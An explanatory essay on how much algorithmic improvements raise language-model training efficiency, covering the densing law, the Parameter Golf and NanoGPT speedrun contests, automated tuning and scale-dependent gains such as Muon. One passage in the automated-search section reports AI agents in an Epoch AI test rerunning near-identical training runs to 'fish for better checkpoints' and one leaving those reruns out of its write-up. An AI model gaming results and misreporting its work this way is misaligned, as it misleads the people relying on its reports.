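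Other experiments partly support this account. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) found that extra depth from looping had 1.19 times as much effect on simple reasoning tasks as extra depth from new layers. Similarly, a model with 1.6 billion parameters and eight parallel streams matched one with 4.4 billion parameters on programming, but only one with 2.8 billion on general tests that rely more on memory.

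In Schwethelm and colleagues' models, by contrast, looping did relatively well on factual questions but made no consistent difference to mathematics problems beyond random variation. The models were small and had little training in mathematics, so the mathematics result is weak evidence about reasoning. The factual result might arise because a model trained on most facts only a few times never fills its storage. Its factual score then depends partly on how well it retrieves what it has stored, which extra calculation could improve.

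### The densing law

If parameters have a limited capacity for facts, the rapid improvement of small models needs an explanation. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), by a team at Tsinghua University, measured that improvement using capability density. A model's capability density is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its benchmark scores, divided by the model's actual number of parameters. A model with 3 billion parameters that scores like a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 2. The highest density among open models doubled about every 3.5 months, which is almost 11-fold growth per year.

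Tsinghua University attributes the trend to better architectures, training algorithms and data processing. *Densing Law of LLMs* describes the effect as a rise in the exponent α, which lowers the loss at a given size. For a model with 70 billion parameters, doubling the density would correspond to raising α by about 0.01.

Architecture can explain only a small part of an 11-fold yearly gain in density. In the experiments above, looping multiplies effective parameters by about 1.4, parallel streams by about 1.8 and attention residuals by about 1.4. Even if these gains combined perfectly, the total would be a factor of about 3.5. Looping and parallel streams also make a model slower or more expensive to run.

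One source is benchmark targeting, because the density calculation starts from benchmark scores. In the Apple study of data selection, choosing training text to target MMLU rather than WinoGrande nearly doubled a model's MMLU score. By that test, the model would look far denser, although its size and architecture were the same. *Densing Law of LLMs* acknowledges that there is no accurate way to measure a model's overall ability.

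Distillation raises density in a different way. Busbridge and colleagues list Google's Gemma models among the families that have benefited from it. A distilled model's higher score reflects a real improvement for its users, but, as with DistilBERT, part of that improvement comes from the compute that trained the teacher. Longer training has a similar effect because it moves a small model closer to its plateau without lowering the plateau.

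Density can also keep doubling while the loss hardly changes. With the 2022 constants, the size term for a model with 70 billion parameters is 0.083. If effective parameters grew 11-fold each year, this term would fall to about 0.037 after one year and about 0.016 after two. The loss would therefore fall by 0.046 in the first year and by only about 0.02 in the second. Small differences in loss can still matter for difficult tasks, but if E is a true floor, even fast growth in effective parameters can lower the loss only slightly.

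The trend disappears in tests of stored facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested about 100 open-weight models and found that newer ones didn't store more facts than older ones of the same size. This fits the storage experiments. A company with better methods might therefore build a small model that reasons as well as a rival's much larger one, but the larger model would probably still store more obscure facts.

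## Do small gains add up when they are combined?

The factor of 3.5 for looping, parallel streams and attention residuals is based on the assumption that each method helps as much alongside the others as it does alone. Developers can't easily check this for a long list of methods, because even twenty methods make 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. Much of the public evidence on combined gains comes from contests in which many people successively add small improvements to the same model.

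### What perfect combination means

Two gains combine perfectly when they multiply. If two methods each cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 1.4, together they should cut it by a factor of 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96. Because logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, the logarithm of the measured gain divided by the logarithm of the predicted gain shows how well the gains combine. If the pair cuts compute by a factor of only 1.6, it has kept about 70% of the separate gains (ln 1.6 / ln 1.96 = 0.70).

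On a log scale, the combined gain in the MIT experiments was about two thirds of the predicted gain (a factor of 7.9 rather than 21.7), and the combined gain from Patel and Han's newer recipe and corpus was a little over 70% of the predicted gain. If the two-thirds figure also held for twenty gains of 5%, they would combine to a factor of 1.9 rather than 2.65.

When methods improve different terms of the scaling law, their compute savings can multiply in full. If a developer picks the best model size and amount of data, the compute needed to reach a given loss is proportional to A^(1/α) × B^(1/β). The 10% cuts to A and B, for example, reduce compute by factors of 1.36 and 1.46 separately and 1.99 together. But at a fixed model size with unlimited data, the cut to B adds no benefit beyond the cut to A.

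Even if gains multiply perfectly, each one lowers the loss by less than the one before. If each of ten tricks removes 10% of what remains of the size term, the first lowers the plateau of a 70-billion-parameter model by 0.008 and the tenth by 0.003.

Two methods may fix the same weakness. If training goes badly because a few values in the network grow too large, a developer can cap those values or lower the learning rate. Either change may recover most of the lost performance, and adding the other would then help little.

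There can also be a limit to how much improving one resource helps. If the chips spend 20% of a run waiting for data, removing the wait makes training 1.25 times as fast, and moving data more efficiently after that won't speed it up further. Sometimes, though, the combined gain is larger than the product of the separate gains. In a run that spends half its time calculating and half waiting, doubling the speed of either part alone makes training 1.33 times as fast. Doubling both makes it twice as fast, which is more than the 1.78 times you would get by multiplying the two gains (1.33 × 1.33).

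Noise also causes a shortfall, by making some of the separate gains look larger than they were. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point end with slightly different losses. Suppose a developer tries 700 changes, none of which has any real effect, and keeps each one that beats the baseline by more than two standard deviations of this noise. About 16 will pass by luck, and they will appear to lower the loss by about 2.4 standard deviations each, on average.

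Real gains also look too large. A change that truly helps by one standard deviation passes this test only about one time in six, and when it passes, its measured gain averages two and a half times its true gain. A company that multiplies the measured gains of the changes that pass will therefore overestimate the combined gain, even if the changes don't interfere with each other.

### Parameter Golf

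OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026. Each entry was a trained model and its training code, together limited to 16 MB. Training had to finish within ten minutes on eight H100 chips. Participants competed for the lowest loss, in bits per byte, on held-back text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The contest drew more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 people, according to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*. OpenAI reproduced every entry on its record leaderboard.

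The best verified score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058, or by 13.6%. In July 2026, Paudel and Sheshappanavar published an analysis of the submissions, in which they searched for 84 techniques. Single techniques rarely improved the score by more than 1%, and it would take about 15 improvements of 1% to produce the whole fall. So small gains clearly did add up to a large one, though more and more slowly:

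| Period | Best verified score at the end | Fall | Main techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–23 March | 1.119 | 0.105 | Longer context when scoring, 6-bit parameters, averaging of parameters during training |
| 23 March–22 April | 1.064 | 0.055 | Larger vocabulary, looped layers, better file compression |
| 23–30 April | 1.058 | 0.006 | Training on the test text after scoring it, mixing in simple word statistics |

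The score fell by about 0.02 a day in the first period and by less than 0.001 a day in the last. A new record had to beat the old one by 0.005 in per-token loss, with enough repeated runs to make luck an unlikely explanation. With the larger vocabulary, that margin is about 0.002 bits per byte, so the final week's total improvement was only about three times the minimum required for a single record.

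One of the largest early gains came from changing how the model was scored, rather than the model itself. The original scoring program cut the test text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, so the model had to predict the start of each block with almost no context. Participants switched to a window that moves forward 64 tokens at a time and gives each scored token 960 tokens of context. This lowered the score by 0.032, about a fifth of the contest's total improvement, but scoring took 16 times as many passes through the model. In the last week, participants were still correcting an error in how the scoring program handled the beginnings of documents.

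Quantisation, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits, brought another large gain. The baseline used 8 bits per parameter. Reducing this to 6 freed about 4 MB, which participants used to add two more layers and make part of each layer wider. The gain depended on combining the two changes, since the larger network didn't fit without the saving and the freed space had no benefit until it was used. Reducing precision further, to one bit or three possible values per parameter, was associated with worse scores.

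The later gains came partly from test-time training, in which the model keeps updating its parameters during the test, using text it has already been scored on. A version that did this in stages lowered the record from 1.061 to 1.058. Paudel and Sheshappanavar conclude that such additions improved the best scores more than new architectures did. They also stress that much of the early progress came from correcting a deliberately simple baseline.

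### What the 84 techniques were worth

Paudel and Sheshappanavar estimated each technique's contribution by comparing the average score of the entries that used it with the average of those that didn't. This method overstates the gains from techniques that arrived late, because the entries that used them already contained the improvements found earlier. GPTQ, a method for rounding parameters with less error, appears to improve the score by 0.155 bits per byte, and a better file compressor by 0.149. The ten largest gains they list add up to 1.53, more than the baseline's entire score of 1.2244.

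The analysis therefore repeated the comparison among the 429 entries with scores below 1.10. Almost every gain shrank to about zero, and those from GPTQ, file compression and looped layers became slightly negative. Four techniques kept gains of 0.025 to 0.032, including value residuals, which pass information from the first layer directly to every later one.

N-gram backoff, which mixes the network's predictions with a table of how often short sequences occur in text, had the largest average gain, at 0.080. But that gain must depend largely on scores that participants reported themselves. Every entry in the comparison scored below 1.10, so an average advantage of 0.080 puts the average n-gram entry below 1.02, well under the best verified score of 1.058.

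The other techniques may still help in a strong model, even if a comparison of entries below 1.10 shows no gain from them. If a technique takes an entry from 1.15 to 1.09, the version without it is excluded from that comparison, so the gain isn't measured. Nearly all strong entries also share the most common techniques, which leaves few entries without them for comparison. Paudel and Sheshappanavar acknowledge that only controlled experiments, which switch off one technique at a time, would show how much each contributes.

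The twelve most common techniques in the strong entries appeared in 222 different combinations, and the most popular combination accounted for only 6% of these entries. So many different combinations had similar results that the techniques seem to partly substitute for one another. If every technique added its full gain to any model, the best entries should use nearly all of them. However, the ten-minute and 16 MB limits also force people to choose among techniques.

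Some gains did combine. OpenAI highlights one record whose author combined improvements from two or three earlier entries and then got a deeper network to work on top of them. OpenAI also found that most participants used AI coding agents and that many submissions were small changes to the leading entries at the time. Both good and bad ideas spread quickly this way. When an entry that broke the rules scored very well, other people's agents sometimes copied it and continued in the same direction.

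### How far the contest tests the plateau

Parameter Golf is less a contest in fast training than its ten-minute limit suggests, because ten minutes is a long time for a network this small. According to Mintlify's copy of the contest documentation, Will DePue trained the unmodified baseline for four hours on about 173 billion tokens. At that speed, ten minutes is enough for about 7 billion tokens, or more than 400 for each of the roughly 16 million parameters that fit into 16 MB at 8 bits each.

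The 24-fold increase in training time improved the baseline's score only from 1.2244 to 1.2074. The longer run reached 1.1749 before quantisation, so rounding the parameters worsened the score by nearly twice as much as the extra training improved it. The best ten-minute entry scored 1.058, which beats even the unrounded network by 0.117. Perhaps 0.03 of that comes from the better scoring window, which DePue's run could have used too. The remaining 0.085 or so is good evidence that many small improvements together can bring a model of fixed file size well below the score that the original recipe approaches.

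However, part of the progress came from using larger networks, because storing parameters in 6 bits lets more of them fit into the file. This helps a company whose chips are short of memory, but it doesn't lower the plateau of a model with N parameters. Test-time training and the sliding window also use extra computation each time the model runs.

The time limit matters most for methods that slow down each training step. Looping is one of them. Each extra pass takes time, so the model trains on less text in a ten-minute run. OpenAI credits one participant with the first leaderboard entry to use looping successfully. That entry repeated only two of its layers, and only from the middle of training onwards. A contest with the same file size and several days of training might have had quite different winners.

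### The NanoGPT speedrun

Speedrun participants race to train a network with about 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb text, using eight H100s. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31, though each record increased speed by only about 4.6% on average.

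These gains combine by definition, unlike the separate gains in a list of compute multipliers, because each new record has to beat a program that already contains the earlier improvements. A trick that overlaps with an existing one gets credit only for what it adds. However, this method doesn't show what a trick would be worth in a different program. The list of records also leaves out failed attempts, which METR calls survivorship bias, so nobody knows how many ideas people tried to find the 77 that worked.

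METR used Anthropic's coding agent to help sort the records by how original each idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as changing a setting or adapting a known technique, contributed a factor of about 21 out of the 31. One participant gained 30% by switching to a newly released software library for attention. The deepest contribution was the Muon optimizer, which cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, a factor of 1.26. That is much smaller than the factor of 2 that Byrnes's critic gave Muon, although an optimizer may well help more in other settings.

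Most of the improvements also came from outside the contest. Techniques that participants imported unchanged gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ones gave 3.0-fold, and ideas invented for the speedrun gave 1.6-fold. The early records came mostly from updating an old recipe with published research. Later participants invented more, and original ideas accounted for a third of the records after January 2025, but these gains were smaller.

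In March 2026, Gundlach estimated that the speedrun showed an improvement of about 1.6 times a year. He treated the contest as a stand-in for progress since GPT-2 appeared in 2019, so he spread a factor of about 30 over seven years. Over the 22 months of the contest itself, the same factor would be about 6.5 times a year. The lower figure is a better measure of progress in the field, because the participants were mostly catching up on several years of research. The ideas they invented themselves account for an improvement of less than 1.3 times a year.

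Gundlach also estimated that nearly all of the gain came from doing fewer calculations, while better use of the chips contributed only a factor of about 1.1. Double counting of hardware therefore can't explain much of the speedrun's factor of 31. This doesn't contradict Byrnes's claim that optimisation was important in earlier years, because the program that started the contest was already well optimised for its hardware.

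The combined improvements work at more than one model size. Gundlach found similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, with the smaller model gaining slightly more. In a parallel contest with a 350-million-parameter model, most of the progress came in one step, when participants carried over the improvements from the smaller contest model. The improvements therefore still worked together in the larger model, though both contest models are very small by commercial standards.

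Some of the gain is probably specific to the contest. Keller Jordan, who founded it, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work in larger models. Gundlach found that the speedrun implies a 6.8-fold gain between 2019 and 2023, while his MIT experiments imply a 2.85-fold gain for the same years. He suspects both that participants have tuned their programs too closely to this one task and that the MIT study missed some real improvements.

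The speedrun can't show how much these methods would lower the plateau, because each run stops as soon as the loss reaches 3.28.

### Automated search for small gains

If progress comes from many small changes, a computer can search for them. In early March 2026, Karpathy had an AI coding agent work on improving *nanochat* on its own for about two days. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training (Fortune, 2026). It worked on a 12-layer network and kept the changes that lowered the loss, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). Karpathy then applied all of these changes to a 24-layer network, and the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

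This makes training 1.12 times as fast, an average gain of about 0.6% per change, well below the 5% used in the compounding arithmetic. It would take more than 50 changes of this size to equal the gain from the switch to the ClimbMix dataset that came just before.

gu-log describes the changes as additive, meaning that each one still helped when the others were in place. The published total is consistent with that but doesn't prove it, because a few good changes could have produced most of the gain. A search like this is also exactly where luck can mislead. With a threshold of two standard deviations, 700 useless changes would produce about 16 apparent winners, not far from the 20 that the agent kept. The test on a larger network is therefore the important part of the result, since changes that had only been lucky would have done nothing there.

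Any change to *nanochat* must work for networks of every depth, which excludes settings that happen to suit only one size. According to Mintlify's copy of the project's documentation, participants should also report the loss, because the benchmark score that decides the contest can be noisy.

A second round of automated tuning improved how the network mixes in information from the previous token, among other things. This cut training time to 1.65 hours, according to Apidog, for a total saving of 18%. The second round made training 1.09 times as fast, a slightly smaller gain than the first round's. The final score was also further above GPT-2's than before, so the agent didn't save time by stopping closer to the target.

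Such a search is cheap at this scale. Training a 12-layer model takes about five minutes on a machine with eight H100s, which costs about $24 an hour, so 700 runs cost roughly $1,400. A rival with the same budget could run a similar search and would probably find many of the same changes. A company whose lead consisted only of gains like these would have to keep searching to stay ahead.

Finding new methods seems to be harder for AI agents than tuning old ones. Prime Intellect tested agents on a version of the speedrun that fixes everything except the optimizer and counts training steps instead of time. In about 10,000 runs, the agents were very good at searching through settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to produce new ideas and needed the latest human records to keep improving. One agent sometimes spent hours adjusting the same few settings. In a follow-up, Prime Intellect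 reported a starting point of 3,290 steps and a best human claim of 2,600. Even years of ideas about optimizers had therefore combined to reduce the number of steps by a factor of only 1.27 from a well-tuned baseline.

Epoch AI set a more demanding test in October 2026 (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new post-training method. The standard for comparison was a method neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the standard method's gain over a strong baseline. But it trained much more slowly, and at equal training time it achieved only 15%. Sol also seems to have arrived at it by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

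Both agents also exploited noise. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and reported the best results. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the purpose was "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model during training). Sol left the repeated runs out of its write-up. This is an extreme case of the selection problem from the 700 useless changes. A company that let agents collect small gains without independent checks could end up with a long list of multipliers that have no effect when combined.

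Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in their training data. Astra got the highest score among the models by rebuilding part of that method, but neither matched the original result. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea, and not just having one, is still a bottleneck. However, they tested only one method, and it applies to post-training, while the speedrun and nanochat concern the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text.

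Evidence from inside a leading company suggests that AI plays a larger role. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a METR investigation which found that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research and development. This is compatible with Epoch's result, because agents that can't invent a major method can still write code, run experiments and find hundreds of half-per-cent improvements.

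## Do gains found on small models survive in large ones?

People and AI agents both look for small improvements on small models, because no company can pay for a full training run to test every idea. The 20 changes that Karpathy's agent found on a 12-layer network still helped on one with 24 layers. But training Llama 3.1 405B took about a million times as much compute as a *nanochat* run, and experiments have found that gains can stay the same, grow or shrink as compute increases.

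### What each change is worth in a small model

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They changed one component at a time, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer's calculation | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
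| AdamW optimizer | SGD optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | Under 1.05 |

Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, and position encoding gives the model the order of the tokens. SGD uses one step size for all parameters, while AdamW adapts the step size for each one.

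The team then built a "retro" transformer that combined an old activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains from updating these four components predicts a 3.55-fold gain, but the measured gain was only 1.33-fold. When the earlier step from the LSTM to the transformer is included, the predicted gain is 21.7-fold and the measured gain 7.9-fold. Both predictions are about 2.7 times too high, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the four small changes.

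Gundlach and colleagues explain this with a car analogy. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't fit it. Someone who tested old parts in a modern car one at a time would therefore overestimate how much each new part had contributed.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain because it depends on the method used to measure it. The team got the figure of 1.33 by fitting curves across many model sizes. Comparing individual training runs, which is closer to how they measured each change alone, gave 2.7 for the four changes together. On a log scale, the combination kept 22% of the separate gains by the first method and 78% by the second.

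### Why a steeper curve makes a gain grow

To see what happens as models get larger, the MIT team trained modern transformers, retro transformers and LSTMs at many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 29 million for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. For each design, they fitted a curve to the lowest loss at each compute budget C:

L = 1.9 + K/C^γ

The 1.9 is their estimate of the irreducible loss. A higher γ means that the rest of the loss falls faster as compute increases.

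| Design | K | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

Setting two of these losses equal gives the compute-equivalent gain. If a transformer trained with compute C_T matches an LSTM trained with C_L, the gain C_L/C_T is proportional to C_T raised to the power (γ_T/γ_L − 1). If γ_T and γ_L are equal, that power is zero and the gain is the same at every budget. For the modern transformer and the LSTM, the power is 0.39, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. This is why the gain was 7.9 at an easy loss target and 29 at a harder one.

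The two transformers have almost the same exponent, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the four small changes as a gain that doesn't depend on scale. They found the same for the switch from SGD to AdamW. This supports the idea that a collection of small gains can carry over to larger models, at least within the range they tested. If the small difference between the exponents (0.093 and 0.089) is real, the gain from the four changes would roughly double as compute rises from 10^15 to 10^22 FLOP.

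### Correcting the balance between size and data

The second scale-dependent gain came from dividing the training budget differently. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase in compute (C) on a larger model, with the number of parameters (N) growing as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens (D) as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would use 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as many tokens. For the same increase, Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 formula, which led to Chinchilla, recommends about 2.8 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as many tokens.

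The correction matters more at larger budgets, as substituting both rules into that formula shows. Under the Kaplan rule, the size term A/N^0.34 falls as C^−0.25, because 0.34 × 0.73 ≈ 0.25, but the data term B/D^0.28 falls only as C^−0.076, because 0.28 × 0.27 ≈ 0.076. Under the Chinchilla rule, both terms fall as C^−0.15. At large budgets, the data term therefore makes up most of the reducible loss under the Kaplan rule, and it falls with about half the exponent of the reducible loss under the Chinchilla rule.

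Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain as how many times less compute the Chinchilla rule needs to match the loss that the Kaplan rule reaches with a compute budget C. For very large budgets, the gain grows as C^0.51, or about 3.2-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. Their formula gives almost no gain at 10^19 FLOP, a 1.2-fold gain at 10^20 and a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10^22. With the constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, the last figure falls to about 2.4-fold, but the gain still grows with compute.

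With Chinchilla's compute budget, the Kaplan rule would give a model with about 810 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens. Developers may not have followed the rule that closely. Gopher, for example, was much smaller and trained on more text. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which rule most models followed, so the calculation may overstate what the field gained.

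The correction also does little for the loss plateau. It helps a developer choose a better model size for a given budget, but it can't improve a model of fixed size that already trains on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

Kaplan and colleagues' error is an example of small experiments giving misleading results. Later researchers traced it to using small models, not counting the parameters that represent the vocabulary, and using a fixed-length warm-up period at the start of training.

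### How the gains reach a factor of 3,360

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their trend value for notable models in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer following the Kaplan rule | 352 |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 |
| The four small changes and mixture of experts | 2.6 |
| All multiplied | About 3,360 |

On a log scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total gain, and the transformer alone accounts for 72%. At 10^16 FLOP, all the changes together might give only about a 20-fold efficiency gain. By this analysis, most of the growth in efficiency came from using a few methods with more compute, and companies with large budgets benefited far more than those with small ones.

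The study's total has changed a lot between versions. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites 21,400 from the 2025 version, which covered years up to 2025 and therefore larger budgets. For the period up to 2023, the abstract of the conference version by Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930, and the current version gives 3,360. Scale-dependent changes accounted for close to 90% of the total in both later versions.

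A small error in the exponents can change the total by a large factor. When the team varied the gap between the transformer's and the LSTM's exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total.

Epoch AI objected that the study extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude of compute, since its LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP. A curve that is steeper in that range may not stay steeper at larger scales. Epoch AI also pointed out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Gains that grow only with compute can't explain that improvement, but better data could.

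The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for every design, but they acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or change how it varies with scale. They also left out better data and everything invented after 2023, including reinforcement learning for reasoning and newer ways of scaling mixtures of experts.

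The study's omissions could lead it to understate scale dependence. For example, it assumes a constant gain of 2 from mixture of experts, based on earlier papers. Forethought cites two other papers, one putting the gain at 7 with 10^22 FLOP and the other at 20 with 10^20 FLOP. The estimates are far apart, but both papers found that the gain grows with compute. If they are right, mixture of experts is, like the transformer, a major improvement whose gain grows with scale.

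The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is fairly good, partly because an earlier study of speech models also found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs. But the figure of 3,360 is a rough extrapolation and could easily be several times too high or too low.

### Why the rate of progress depends on the reference

Scale dependence also explains the example in the first section, where the efficiency of mixture-of-experts models grew by 63% a year compared with LSTMs but not at all compared with ordinary transformers. The training compute of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rises 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, this growth in compute alone will raise the advantage by more than half each year. Anyone using the LSTM as the reference will count that increase as algorithmic progress, even if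 nobody has invented anything new.

The advantage of mixture-of-experts models over ordinary transformers does not grow with scale, because the study assumes a constant gain of 2, which gives both designs the same exponent. If Forethought's sources are right, progress by this measure would be above zero but much slower than progress measured against LSTMs.

Using the study's 2025 version, Forethought reports a 155-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 with compute held at 10^18 FLOP, compared with 21,400-fold when compute budgets grow. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer. A company competing today should compare its methods with those its rivals use now, because an improvement over LSTMs gives it no lead over other companies that also use transformers.

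### Gains that shrink with size

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues classified improvements as compute-independent if they should help at every scale and compute-dependent if they help mainly in large models. They tested several improvements at two model sizes, training each model for 50,000 steps. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

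| Change | Expected type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention is a faster way of doing the same attention calculation. Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing stored values, and sparse attention uses only some of the earlier tokens. The gains from multi-query and sparse attention grew with model size, as expected. But the supposedly independent gains shrank, together falling by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size.

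These results are weak evidence for a trend because the study tested only two model sizes and trained neither model to convergence. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. In the larger model, sparse attention ended with a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542), which should give a gain of at least 1 by the study's definition. The results on whether gains combine are more encouraging than MIT's. In the smaller model, the three separate gains multiply to about 3.65, close to the measured combined gain of 3.48.

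There is much more evidence on Muon, the optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun. Unlike AdamW, the usual choice, Muon treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and makes each update about equally large in every direction, so that a few dominant directions don't determine most of what the layer learns.

Moonshot found that Muon's advantage shrank when it trained larger models on more text. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) traced the problem to parameters that kept growing during training. Moonshot added weight decay to limit this growth and rescaled the updates so that matrices of different shapes changed at similar rates. In a test with 800 million parameters and 100 billion tokens, the original Muon learned faster at first, but the version with weight decay reached a lower loss than both the original and AdamW. With both changes, Muon needed about 52% of the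 compute that AdamW did to reach the same loss, a 1.9-fold gain in compute efficiency.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) attributed many such gains to comparing a new optimizer with a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely used training recipe for a 100-million-parameter model, correcting the learning rate alone made AdamW twice as fast. They tuned eleven optimizers on models with 130 million to 520 million parameters, then used the results to predict good settings for a model with 1.2 billion.

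No optimizer beat tuned AdamW by more than about 1.4 times. Muon's gain fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, where it averaged 66.98 on the benchmarks and AdamW averaged 67.15. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would have slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter.

### Whether poor tuning explains the shrinkage

Qiu, Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025). They derived rules for adjusting the learning rate to the network's width and depth, and found that weight decay should be inversely proportional to width. With these rules, Muon and two related optimizers kept a gain of about 1.4 at every size. When they left the settings unchanged as the models grew,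 the gain quickly disappeared. Another plausible rule, which made both Muon's learning rate and its weight decay inversely proportional to width, reduced its gain to below 1.1 for the largest model.

That is close to Wen and colleagues' result, which their tuning may explain. As models grew, they readjusted AdamW's learning rate and weight decay, but only Muon's learning rate, because its other settings had seemed stable in small models. They also checked AdamW's predicted settings with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but didn't report one for Muon. The amount of training data may also explain the result, because their lowest figure for Muon came from models trained on 160 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 in the study by Qiu and colleagues.

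Small tuning errors matter because loss falls slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues calculate that when loss falls as C^−0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change of about 40% in estimated compute. A slightly wrong learning rate can therefore hide a 1.4x gain in compute efficiency or make one appear where there is none.

*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) proposed changing Muon's weight decay during training and suggested that the benefit would increase with model size. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) compared this version with ordinary Muon on mixtures of experts with between 1.9 million and 15 million active parameters. The new version had a gain of 1.52 when both used the same settings, but 1.03 after Xin tuned each separately. The small remaining advantage did grow with model size, but all of these models were tiny.

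Other results on Muon vary considerably:

- *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that it needed 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW, a gain of 1.11 to 1.18.
- *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that the original Muon got worse as models grew, while a variant called D-Muon performed consistently.
- *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) measured a gain of 1.55 and found almost the same slope for Muon and AdamW, which would make the gain independent of scale.

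The third result depends on a curve that relates loss only to compute. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) warns that such curves combine model size and data into one number, which can hide a speed-up that shrinks as models grow. In theory, Muon's gain could instead increase with model size. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) found a scaling exponent of 0.31 for a Muon-like method in a simplified model, compared with 0.16 for an AdamW-like one. But only the last layer of that model learns, and the paper leaves open whether the result applies to real language models.

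Companies have used Muon to train much larger models than any of these experiments tested. Moonshot used a variant for Kimi K2, and Zhipu AI used Muon for GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters, according to PyTorch. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) describes its use in DeepSeek-V4. So Muon's benefits are unlikely to disappear at 7 billion parameters. But Muon also needs less memory than AdamW during training, so its adoption doesn't prove that larger models still learn 1.4 times as fast with it.

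For a model of fixed size, whether gains survive longer training matters more than whether they survive in larger models. Wen and colleagues found that the gains of Muon and similar optimizers grew when they trained a model of the same size on more data. This would happen if these optimizers plateaued at a lower loss than AdamW, because AdamW would need ever more data to match a loss close to its own plateau. It could also happen over a limited range if they approached the same plateau faster.

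The best optimizer also changed with the amount of data. Muon was best when models trained on 20 to 80 tokens per parameter, but another optimizer, Soap, did better at 320 tokens per parameter in a model with 300 million parameters. Companies may train for much longer than that, so a short test could lead them to choose the wrong optimizer.

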